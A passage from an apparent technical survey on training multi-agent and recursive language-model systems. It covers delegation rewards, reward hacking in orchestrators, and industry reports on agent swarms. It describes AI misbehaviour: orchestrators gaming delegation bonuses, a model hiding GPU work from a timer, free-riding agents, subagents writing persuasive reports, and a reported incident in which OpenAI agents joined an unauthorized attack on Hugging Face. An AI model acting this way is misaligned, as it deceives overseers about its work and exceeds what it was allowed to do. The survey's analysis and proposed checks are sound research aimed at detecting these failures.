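FoldAct trains on a random half of the turns to save computation. A training step took 934 seconds, compared with 4,847 seconds when training on the full history at every turn, a reported speedup of 5.19 times. But the full-history version ran out of memory, so it wasn't a practical alternative, and the comparison leaves out folding methods that train on every turn. Dropping the consistency term cut the step to 98 seconds, 49.6 times faster than full-history training, but that term kept training from collapsing.

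### Recursive language models

A folding agent starts with the whole question in its context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that instead stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then writes code, which might cut a long transcript into 50 slices, call a language model on each slice and combine the answers. Each call's context contains only the text that the code passes to it. The calls can run in a loop, so the model doesn't have to write a separate instruction for each one.

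On a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58.0 as a recursive model. The recursive calls in that experiment went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5 wasn't calling itself.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small recursive model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, to imitate a much larger one, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The larger model made 2,250 attempts at 750 tasks, and they discarded those that scored zero or ended after one turn. After some further filtering and correction, they trained the small model to reproduce the main run's turns from the remaining 1,072 attempts. They left out the text of the sub-calls because they considered answering a question about a short passage ordinary work for a language model. Scores on four tests rose by a median of 28%. The sub-calls received no final reward, so in this respect they resemble frozen subagents,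 although training on the main run also changes them if both use the same weights.

In a second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens improved on inputs of up to a million. The paper doesn't say whether the updates included the sub-calls' tokens, so it's unclear whether the sub-calls learned directly from the final reward.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train every level of a tree of agents. The same network serves as the first agent, the agents it starts, and the agents those start in turn. Each agent is scored on its own task, and the developer can add a bonus based on the success rate of the agents it started directly. The method gives every level of the tree the same total weight in the update, because the many short runs at the bottom would otherwise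 dominate it.

They compared this with passing the first agent's reward down to everyone. The task was a crafting game in which making one item can require making others first:

| Reward for the agents below the first | Levels weighted equally | Not weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Own subtask | 89% | 75% |
| First agent's result | 79% | 61% |

Subtask rewards did better in both columns, unlike in the number task by Jha and colleagues, where individual rewards nearly eliminated cooperation. The difference makes sense because the parent in the crafting game needs the item it asked for, and the program can check whether the child made it. The experiment therefore supports subtask rewards where a local score covers nearly everything that matters, but it provides little evidence about open-ended research. The weighting mattered at least as much as the choice of reward.

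### Four criteria for one agent or several

Four questions help to decide whether a system trains one agent or a team. Do the parts share weights? Do they share a context? Do they share a reward? Does each part end separately? The table compares the systems above with an ordinary agent and with MATPO, the co-trained team by Mo and colleagues:

| System | Shared weights | What the delegated part can read | What its training depends on | Ends separately |
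|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single agent | yes | everything so far | final result | no |
| Context folding | yes | main thread and its own work | final result, with penalties | yes |
| RLM-Qwen3-8B | yes | text passed to it | no training on its own text | yes |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | yes | text passed to it | its own subtask | yes |
| MATPO | yes | instruction, user's question and its own work | final result | yes |

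Shared weights don't settle whether a system is one agent or several, because MATPO is generally called a team even though its orchestrator and subagents share weights. A shared reward doesn't settle it either, since MATPO's orchestrator and subagents share one, while the instances of the single network in Recursive Agent Optimization don't.

The separate endings of calls are better evidence of whether a system has one agent or several. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), calls form a stack in which only the top context is active, and a call ends by passing an answer to the context below. An ordinary agent can look back at any step of its own reasoning, but the main thread of a folding agent can't look back into a branch, so it depends on the branch's message as an orchestrator depends on a subagent's report. In the Dec-POMDP model, actors are separate when each must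 choose its actions based on its own limited history. By that standard, the branch and the later main thread are two actors.

Unlike subagents in most teams, a folding branch starts with the main thread's full context, though it returns only a message. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such visibility affects learning. They trained models on the same recursive computations, showing them either the complete record or only the current subproblem. With enough data, the models that saw everything caught up on familiar problems, but they failed on records only modestly longer than those in training. They could learn shortcuts that an isolated call can't use, such as copying a nearby value that happened to match the answer. But the advantage of isolation depends on the subproblem being completely specified, which may be why MATPO's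 subagents did better when they also saw the user's question.

Context folding with a shared final reward is therefore best understood as multi-agent training in which each subagent starts with a copy of the orchestrator's context. Sun and colleagues also say that context folding can be interpreted as a multi-agent system.

### The same update under two names

The mathematics supports this reading. Without the penalties, all tokens in an attempt have the same advantage, and when the attempts come from the current weights, the ratio $r$ is 1. If the main thread counts as the orchestrator and each branch as a subagent, each attempt then contributes the same sum $g(\tau)$ over instances and tokens as a rollout by a co-trained team with shared weights, apart from the division by the number of tokens. The training program by Sun and colleagues also stores each branch as a separate sequence, as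 a program would for a subagent.

Only the context differs between a folded branch and an isolated subagent. Both contexts contain the instruction and the agent's own work, but the branch's also contains the question and the main thread. Suppose the main thread already shows that the American was born 20 years before anyone on the Chinese list. The branch can then learn to leave out a two-year doubt about the Chinese birth year, because it won't affect the answer. The subagent doesn't have the information to identify such cases, so the same reward can teach it only a general habit of mentioning or omitting doubts.

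The name still matters because it affects which decisions people question. Calling a branch "the same agent" makes it seem natural for the branch to work towards the final answer, as earlier steps in an agent's reasoning are expected to support later ones, while calling it a subagent makes a reward that depends on what happens after it ends look like a developer's choice. Descriptions often blend the two. For example, Prime Intellect, which builds training software, calls the models in its recursive system "fresh instances of itself".

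Recursive Agent Optimization shows that a developer can choose whether instances share the final reward even when one network calls itself. In context folding, the developer could reward branches separately by having a judge score each one on its assignment and giving the final reward only to the main thread. FoldGRPO already runs a judge on every branch, but only to penalize work outside the assignment, so a branch that stays on topic but words its message to steer the final answer gets no penalty. Even with a separate reward, the branch would still share the main thread's weights and read its text, so the developer might also have to separate the weights and text to keep the branch's horizon short.

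## Detecting reward hacking in delegation and parallel spawning

Sun and colleagues had to use penalties to get their folding model to delegate neatly. Other developers give a bonus for delegating, and an orchestrator can sometimes earn it without helping to solve the task. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Learned delegation can also fail without hacking, for example when one agent gradually stops contributing. Both kinds of failure are often invisible in the final score, because a team can waste most of its work and still answer correctly.

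### PARL's bonuses for delegating

PARL, the method that trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator over frozen subagents, uses three rewards. For an answer $y$ to a task $x$, the orchestrator receives

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The task reward $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the outcome, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is a bonus for starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on the share of subagents that finish their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the bonuses. Zhang describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for genuine speedup, but the Kimi Team calls it an instantiation reward, given for starting subagents whether or not they save time. Idle subagents can therefore earn it, though they couldn't earn a reward for speedup.

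The bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, a poor local optimum in which the orchestrator does everything alone. Suppose an untrained orchestrator solves 40% of tasks alone but only 25% with subagents, because it writes bad instructions, and that with practice the team could reach 60%. If only the final score counts, training discourages delegation, and the orchestrator never gets that practice. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.25 to 0.45, above the 0.40 for working alone, so training favors delegation.

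*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a system that calls agents and tools in the same way. When reinforcement learning started from a base model, most early calls were malformed and failed, and the orchestrator increasingly answered directly. Training it first to imitate good examples, including recoveries from errors, made the later reinforcement learning more stable.

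The completion bonus is meant to prevent *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without really dividing the task. Subagents with vague or impossible assignments are less likely to finish, so they lower the bonus.

The Kimi Team gradually lowers both weights to zero during training. Otherwise the bonuses would keep favouring delegation where it doesn't help. For example, if a single agent solves an easy question 90% of the time and a team 80%, a bonus of 0.2 would still give the team the higher average reward, 1.0 against 0.9. But if the weights fall before the team has become better than a single agent, serial collapse can return. Zhang notes that the exact schedule isn't public and suggests basing such schedules on measured progress instead of the number of training steps. A developer could, for instance, lower the weights only once the team beats the orchestrator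 working alone on held-out tasks.

Accuracy and parallelism rose together in the Kimi Team's training curves. That is encouraging, but the bonuses would have increased parallelism whether or not it was useful.

### When every rollout fails

The bonuses matter most when no attempt solves the task. In this invented group of four rollouts, every task reward is 0, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of subagents divided by 10, $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subagents that finish (0 if there are none), and both weights are 0.2. The last column shows what would change if rollout 2 had succeeded.

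| Rollout | Subagents started | Subagents finished | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage if rollout 2 had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.01 |
| 2. Four real subtasks | 4 | 2 | 0.18 | −0.14 | +1.64 |
| 3. Ten copies of the whole task | 10 | 1 | 0.22 | +0.14 | −0.52 |
| 4. Ten trivial subtasks | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | +1.41 | −0.11 |

Since the task rewards are all equal, only the bonuses determine what training reinforces. The strategy that earns the most reward is to start ten subagents and ask each for something trivial, such as the definition of "billionaire". The completion bonus makes this worse, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish. But a single success in the group would make the advantage of the trivial subtasks negative.

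With GRPO, annealing the bonus weights doesn't help in groups where every attempt fails until the weights are almost exactly zero. When both weights fall from 0.2 to 0.02, the total rewards and their standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. Versions of GRPO that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoid this, because their advantages shrink along with the bonuses. A developer can also count how many groups have identical task rewards but still produce an update, and leave the bonuses out of those groups later in training.

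*Kevin* (2025), which trains language models to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), describes the same mechanism in practice. When a small model couldn't write a correct program, the only attempts with a positive reward were probably those that copied or called the reference program, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately. A stronger base model helped, but its programs still used an existing library for the difficult operations. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's operators.

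Another remedy is to give the bonus only for correct answers. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trains a single model to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. One version rewards accuracy alone in 80% of training steps. In the remaining steps, a correct answer receives 1.2 if the model reasoned in parallel and 1.0 if it didn't, and any other answer receives −1.0. If every attempt in a group fails, they all receive the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce the ones that added trivial branches. However, an orchestrator trained this way would get no bonus for delegating until an attempt with subagents first succeeds, and the bonus would be most useful before then. If every attempt in a group is correct, the bonus alone again determines which ones training reinforces.

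### Critical steps

A limit on time can discourage pointless delegation without any bonus. The Kimi Team limits the number of *critical steps*, which counts only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

$$C = \sum_{t} \big(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\big)$$

Each stage $t$ begins when the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps in that stage, usually 1, and subagent $i$ takes $s_{t,i}$. The number of critical steps, $C$, is the total over all stages.

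If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage takes 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 62 steps into 21, 21 and 20, the stage takes 1 + 21 = 22. Under a limit of 30 critical steps, only the balanced team finishes. An agent that did all the work alone would need about 62.

According to the Kimi Team's announcement, more subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. But the measure also doesn't penalize them unless they lengthen that path. The balanced team could start another 97 subagents that each take 21 steps. The team would then use 2,100 steps, but the stage would still count as 22 steps. The measure discourages uneven splits but neither rewards nor discourages idle subagents.

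Measuring acceleration as a ratio is riskier, because useless work can improve the ratio. *Parason* (2026), which also trains one model to reason along parallel branches, uses

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{latency}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

where $L_{\text{latency}}$ is the number of tokens on the longest path and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens in all branches. If the longest path has 8,000 of 16,000 tokens, $\eta$ is 0.5. Adding four redundant branches of 6,000 tokens alongside a longer one raises $\eta$ to 0.8, although the answer arrives no sooner. *Parason* caps its acceleration reward and also penalizes a long critical path directly.

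*ThreadWeaver* (2025) uses a similar ratio and discusses redundant branches as a potential hack. To guard against this, it limits each attempt to 40,000 tokens, keeps the bonus small and capped, and first trains the model on sensible examples of parallel reasoning. It reports that the capped bonus was enough to keep acceleration high without harming the reasoning.

Duplicate work isn't always wasteful. *Parason* distinguishes parallel subtasks, which save time, from parallel trials, which use extra tokens to improve accuracy. It may be sensible to have three subagents run the same difficult search, so a developer can't identify spurious parallelism just by counting similar subtasks.

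### Why activity is a poor measure

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, published in August, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems from eight tasks. They measured the average number of subagents running at once, which they call the parallelism rate, and compared it with

$$\text{Parallelism gain} = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

The numerator adds up the time of every model call and tool call, and $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time the task actually took.

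Running more subagents in parallel didn't reliably make teams faster. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but its speed gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number of subagents. Kimi K2.5's average accuracy across the eight tasks was 32.8 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on whether the orchestrator avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

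Even parallelism gain can overstate how much time a team saves. If ten subagents each spend a minute on the same useless search, the gain for that minute is close to 10, but the team has saved no time. A better test compares the team's time with how long a single agent takes to reach an equally good result. The Kimi Team's reported speedups are based on this kind of comparison.

PARL's bonus may not be the cause of Kimi K2.5's high parallelism rate. Qwen3.5-397B also had a much higher rate than most of the other models, and SwarmBench's instructions and tools may differ from those in Kimi's training. SwarmBench can't be used to detect serial collapse, because it doesn't let orchestrators use tools or answer by themselves.

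SwarmBench also counts the cost of every instance in dollars, which helps separate the benefit of using a team from the benefit of spending more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator, a team scored 40.5 on long-text generation. A single agent using the same model scored 26.2, and 31.3 when it could keep revising until it had spent as much as the team. Extra spending therefore accounts for about a third of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the other models in the pool from which the orchestrator could choose subagents.

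### Agents that stop contributing

When all agents share a final reward, one can free ride by letting the others do the work and still receive full credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in ReMA, a trained language model team in which a planner and a reasoner take turns. One network plays both roles, and every turn gets the same advantage from the final answer.

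The researchers measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. After training, the reasoner had much less, and it often wrote nothing or repeated what the planner had said. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three out of 500 problems, so the change in behavior would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner's influence stayed below its level before training.

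Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how ReMA's training program weights turns. It divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns, so a turn in a two-turn rollout counts three times as much as one in a six-turn rollout. Among successful rollouts, this favours short ones, and rollouts with a lazy agent tended to be short early in training. They also claim that short failures get a smaller penalty, but their formula implies the opposite, since it penalises each turn in a short failure more heavily. If lazy and active rollouts succeed equally often, the extra reward and extra penalty cancel on average, unless a rollout's length also depends on whether it succeeds. In the experiments, removing the division reduced free riding but didn't eliminate it.

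A simpler cause may also contribute. In the four-rollout example, subagent A received no reward for accuracy because the orchestrator repaired all its errors. The reasoner likewise receives no reward for accuracy when the planner can solve the problem itself.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy includes a reward for influence, averaged over messages that express similar ideas. This can discourage blank replies, but an influential message isn't necessarily useful. A wrong report stated confidently may change the next message more than a correct one that confirms the orchestrator's earlier conclusion.

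### Moving work to where it is free

An orchestrator that is penalized only for its own tokens can reduce its penalty by having subagents do the writing. Suppose it loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it writes. If it solves a task alone in 20,000 tokens, it loses 0.20 points. If it instead writes 2,000 tokens of instructions for three subagents that write 15,000 tokens each, it loses only 0.02 points, although the team has used 47,000 tokens. If the penalty counted every token the team used, the orchestrator would lose 0.47 points by delegating, compared with 0.20 by working alone.

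This is a prediction about delegation, but something very similar has happened in GPU programming. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write fast GPU programs and timed them on the processor's main stream, a queue of operations. Of 250 generated programs, 82 moved work to additional streams that the timer didn't measure, which made the programs appear 18 times faster overall. The developers found that changing the prompt wasn't enough, so they made the timer wait for every stream to finish.

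The equivalent fix for a team is to penalize the orchestrator for the resources its subagents use, even if the subagents are frozen. Chen and colleagues count all the workers' tokens, weighted by the capacity of each worker's model, and use the same measure in training and evaluation. *E³-Orch* (2026) likewise penalizes its orchestrator for the resources used in executing the rollout. A limit on critical steps doesn't do this, because the slowest subagent is the only one whose steps count toward the limit.

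### Reports that persuade

*ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for managing subagents, treats delegation as a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on others who have information or abilities it lacks. Its main agent can read only text, so it has to send images and recordings to subagents. If a subagent describes a photograph wrongly, the main agent can't check the description against the photograph.

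How much a subagent gains from persuasion depends on how it is rewarded. If the orchestrator or a judge model grades the subagent, confident wording can directly raise its reward. Under a shared final reward, persuading the orchestrator of a falsehood usually lowers the subagent's reward, because the checker still marks the answer wrong. Leaving out a doubt can still raise the reward, as in the Forbes example.

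Zhang's survey reports that agents in debate-style systems wrote longer messages when a judge scored those messages. It also warns that a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift along with them until its grades mean little. Separate tests of the judge can reveal this drift but don't prevent it. Where the task allows, a stronger remedy is to base the grade on something that wording can't influence, such as the result of a formal proof checker. These incentives suggest that subagents will learn to write reports specifically to persuade an orchestrator, but this is still a prediction.

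### Warning signs and checks

Training logs can show most of these failures early, although the evidence that they happen in practice varies:

| Failure | Warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serial collapse | The number of subagents falls towards zero, even on tasks where teams do better | The Kimi Team calls it a common failure; *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* observed a similar collapse |
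| Spurious parallelism | The number of subagents rises, but scores and speed don't | The Kimi Team describes it without saying how often it happened; *ThreadWeaver* treats it as a possibility |
| Free riding | An agent's messages are blank, copied or easy to ignore | Observed in ReMA, a team of two |
| Uncharged work | The orchestrator writes fewer tokens while the team writes more | Predicted for delegation; observed in GPU programs |
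| Persuasive reports | Judges' grades rise, but accuracy against the sources doesn't | Predicted for orchestrators; longer messages observed with judges |

A warning sign can have a harmless cause. For example, the number of subagents should fall if the orchestrator learns to answer easy questions alone. Three checks on the trained team help find the cause.

The most direct check is to remove a subagent. The developer deletes its report from a saved rollout, has the orchestrator finish the task, and repeats this over many tasks. If the average score doesn't change, the subagent was either idle or duplicating another agent's work. Removing all the subagents with overlapping assignments together distinguishes the two cases, because the score falls if any of them was useful. With 400 tasks, a success rate near one half and independent runs, the difference in success rate with and without the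 reports has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so this check can miss small contributions.

Replacing the report gives more detail about how the orchestrator uses it:

- A plain rewrite keeps the facts and doubts but removes the persuasive wording. If a judge's grade drops, the wording was earning some of it.
- A planted error shows whether the orchestrator checks what it reads. If the final answer stays correct, the orchestrator has either caught the error or ignored the report, and its written reasoning may show which.
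- A report known to be correct shows whether the subagent was at fault. *ClawArena-Team* points out that a team can fail even when the main agent faithfully passes on correct reports, because only the combined answer counts.

As a last check, the developer recalculates the rewards of saved rollouts with every instance's tokens included, then compares the team with a single agent on the same total budget. If the orchestrator's apparent savings disappear, it was shifting token use to its subagents. The developer should weight each token by the price of the model that generated it, since a raw count would let the orchestrator look efficient by sending work to a more expensive model.

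## What developers have reported about trained agent swarms

Developers can run these checks on their own logs, but outsiders mostly rely on what companies publish about *agent swarms*, a common name for large teams of instances. Announcements often mix claims about training, deployment and benefit. Training claims describe which instances learned and from what reward. Deployment claims describe what the product can run, such as the number of subagents. Benefit claims compare the team with something else, ideally a single agent on the same budget. A large swarm that works well could have been trained with almost any reward, or not trained as a team at all.

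### Moonshot AI's Kimi swarms

Moonshot AI has disclosed a training method. It trained Kimi K2.5 with PARL, which keeps the subagents frozen, and Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* names the same method for the next version. The figures for K2.5 below come from The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*, and all of them are company claims:

| | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) |
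|---|---|---|
| Subagents | up to 100 | up to 300 |
| Tool calls per task | up to 1,500 | over 4,000 |
| Speed compared with one agent | up to 4.5 times | about 4.5 times |

The subagent counts are limits, and a typical task may use far fewer. With every subagent running, K2.5 would average 15 tool calls per subagent and K2.6 about 13, so K2.6 runs more subagents without giving each a longer job. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* allots 4,000 steps to each of the 300 subagents, or 1.2 million in total. That is probably a misreading, since Moonshot gives the figure per task, and MPost's *The Rise Of Agent Swarms* also applies it to the whole team.

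The speed advantage stayed about the same from K2.5 to K2.6, although the limit on subagents tripled. Moonshot reported that K2.6 needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps on large searches, which matches the speedup it had already reported for K2.5, so it may have carried the figure over. Alternatively, extra subagents may save little time once the total time depends on the slowest one. When given the same demonstration task of finding the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches, K2.5 started 100 subagents and K2.6 started 300, but these counts don't show whether the larger team found better answers or finished sooner.

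Moonshot does report one gain in accuracy. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a single agent scored 15.9% and a team 33.3%, with about 40% fewer critical steps. Moonshot doesn't name the model it used, but K2.6's announced score on BrowseComp is 83.2%, so the comparison must come from a weaker model or a more restrictive setup. A gain that large may not carry over to K2.6. The reduction in steps corresponds to a speedup of about 1.7 times, well below 4.5, perhaps because a search for one obscure fact is harder to divide than a list of 100 niches. Moonshot also warns that swarm tasks use far more of a customer's quota than ordinary tasks, so some of the benefit may come from the extra usage.

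Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced a larger model, K3, in July 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi AI with K3* advertises a swarm option for it. That option doesn't show that Moonshot trained K3 in the same way as K2.6. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that a further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. A Chinese news article, *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026), reports that Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes, or isolated temporary computers, while training and testing K3, but this doesn't show whether agents learned together. The article adds that Moonshot has released K3's weights but not all of its training data, reward models and training pipeline. Outsiders can therefore measure how well a K3 swarm performs, but they can't recover the reward from the weights.

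Moonshot has named its method for K2.5 and K2.6, but even those results provide little evidence about shared rewards, because the subagents were frozen and didn't learn from the final reward. Avalon-M1 trained every instance on one collective reward, so it is a much closer example of shared rewards.

### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The Decoder's *What comes after o1* reported that OpenAI was recruiting for a multi-agent research team when o1, its first reasoning model, was new. Noam Brown, the researcher who announced the openings, discussed the results in interviews in September 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he said OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

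This description doesn't specify the reward. It could be a shared final reward, an individual reward with a bonus for helping, or a judge's grade of each agent's cooperation. It's also unclear whether every instance in a team learns or only some.

Brown called multi-agent behavior "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Interruptions by teammates also disrupted the much smaller models that Jha and colleagues trained. Brown attributed OpenAI's eventual success mainly to its models becoming more general and powerful. He didn't say what else changed, so it's unclear from his account how much the reward contributed.

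The same month, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In the introduction to his podcast interview *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) said the agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. That is an average of 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 per second. One agent working at that rate would need about 100 years to process all 130 billion.

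Understanding AI reports that Brown nevertheless told Patel he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", and gave most of it to the underlying model. He also had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are expensive.

These statements are consistent if a single agent could have found the proof eventually. Brown told Patel that multi-agent work is a way to use more computation in parallel. He considers it less efficient than a single agent, which has all the context. A single agent might need much less than 100 years because it would avoid some of the team's duplicated work.

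Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated the size of this loss for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. He borrows a parameter from economics, $\lambda$, that measures how well a task divides among workers. In its usual form, $N$ agents make progress faster than one agent by a factor of

$$N^{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, ten agents work ten times as fast as one. Ord estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, so ten agents work about three to five times as fast and use two to three times as many tokens for the same progress. For 10,000 agents, the speedup would be between 100 and about 630. If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, one agent would have needed between one and six years instead of 88 hours. The range may not hold for a different model and such a large team, but it shows how Brown can give the swarm little credit for solving the problem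 even though the swarm saved much time.

Credit is hard to divide into percentages when the result depends on both the model and the team. Removing either the strong model or the swarm might have prevented a proof within 88 hours. Brown also told Patel that good science on multi-agent scaling at this size doesn't exist yet, so his 10% is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. The figure is for the use of a team, so even an exact number wouldn't separate the benefit of training the agents together from the benefit of running many copies.

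### Anthropic's results for different team sizes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, gives results for teams of different sizes. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought a much larger gain than adding agents beyond ten. Given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time. If Ord's range applied here, ten agents would need roughly six to ten hours to match 100 agents working for two.

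A paper by researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley, also from September, suggests that teams of agents can sometimes get better results as well as save time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and the single agent could not do one task at all. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The newsletter cautions that this is based on a few examples.

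Earlier Claude models also did better on BrowseComp as teams. The Opus 4.6 scores come from a system card by Anthropic, and R&D World (2026) compiled the others from the company's cards. The last column shows how much of the distance to a perfect score the team closed:

| Model | Single agent | Team | Share of the remaining distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 17% |
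| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The growing gains could mean that newer models coordinate better, that they make better use of extra tokens, or that the later teams had larger token budgets. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with equal budgets.

Leaked answers can also distort such comparisons. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 scores after an improved check found more cases where the model had reached an answer in an unintended way. It marked three of the single agent's answers wrong. For the team, it reran 11 problems with the leaks removed, and eight answers were still correct. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, so the gap didn't change. But a team usually runs more searches than a single agent, so it has more chances to find a leaked answer. Developers should check for leaks before attributing a team's higher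 score to teamwork.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) says that early testers found Opus 5.5 better at delegating work to other agents. Their testimony is about the finished product, so, like the scores for different team sizes, it can't show what in training caused the result. A model trained without other agents could also get better at delegating as it became more capable.

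### Teams in everyday products

Many deployed agent teams need little cooperation. Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin, says that most multi-agent setups are limited to read-only subagents, such as those that search the web or a codebase, and that these are more like tool calls than collaborators. A model can use such subagents without being trained as part of a team, as the untrained version of *WideSeek-R1* did.

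Other products let agents talk to each other directly. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) describes an experimental feature of Anthropic's Claude Code, off by default, in which several instances exchange messages and share a task list. OpenAI would like its personal assistants, called Dots, to communicate with one another, but a member of its technical staff said on December 1 that the company wasn't actively working on this. OpenAI's reports about training agents with messaging tools therefore don't show that agents cooperate in all of its products.

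Agents' ability to exchange messages is also weak evidence that they share a reward. In an Anthropic experiment that Exame describes, agents bought and sold used goods for 69 employees and agreed on 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. The buyers' and sellers' agents negotiated these deals even though their interests were partly opposed.

### What the July 2026 incident can show about training

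In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face. They organized themselves into teams and, in some cases, made sacrifices for the group.

Some commentators see the main cause as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers didn't intend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #178*, argues that OpenAI wrongly presented the incident as mostly a problem of infrastructure and safeguards. On this view, training had produced models that try to complete their tasks even by means they know the user wouldn't want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who speaks only for himself here, makes a related argument in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly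 cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Both arguments would also apply to a single agent.

Understanding AI is more concerned about training for teamwork. It connects the agents' sophisticated cooperation with OpenAI's multi-agent training. It warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink, that agents may persuade each other to pursue goals no user wants, and that outside agents could trick a cooperative model into working against its user.

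These explanations are compatible, because misalignment could lead an agent to pursue a goal and cooperation could make that goal easier to achieve. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding on its own to break a rule. In a group of 1,000, at least one will do so about 63% of the time, if their decisions are independent. The damage is limited to what one agent can do if the others ignore it, but could be much greater if they have learned to support their teammates, even though each agent is no more likely to break a rule on its own.

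A shared reward could contribute to both parts. It reinforces sacrifices that raise the team's score, whereas an individual reward discourages them. And if Christiano is right that models learn to want high scores, a shared reward could teach them to want a high score for the whole team. But models could also learn to sacrifice from an individual reward with a bonus for helping, or from the many examples of teamwork in the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning. Brown's description doesn't specify the reward, so there is no good basis for attributing the agents' behavior to a shared one.

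A controlled experiment could provide that basis. OpenAI could take a model from before its multi-agent training and train two copies on the same tasks with the same messaging tools, one with a shared reward and one with individual rewards, then test both in a sealed simulation, alone and in groups. If single agents from both copies broke rules equally often, but groups with the shared reward did more damage, the shared reward would have made joint action more effective without making agents more likely to misbehave alone. If single agents trained on the shared reward also broke more rules, the reward would have affected individual behavior as well as teamwork.

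Outside assessors may soon provide some evidence about OpenAI's training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16, 2026. One, Apollo Research, will have access to relevant training data and plans to publish a report examining the claim that training did not incentivize subversion, meaning models covertly working against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, so the published report may not include details of the rewards. A finding that training did not reward subversion would also not show whether training made agents more effective when they act together without permission.

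## Whether a short-lived subagent learns the orchestrator's horizon

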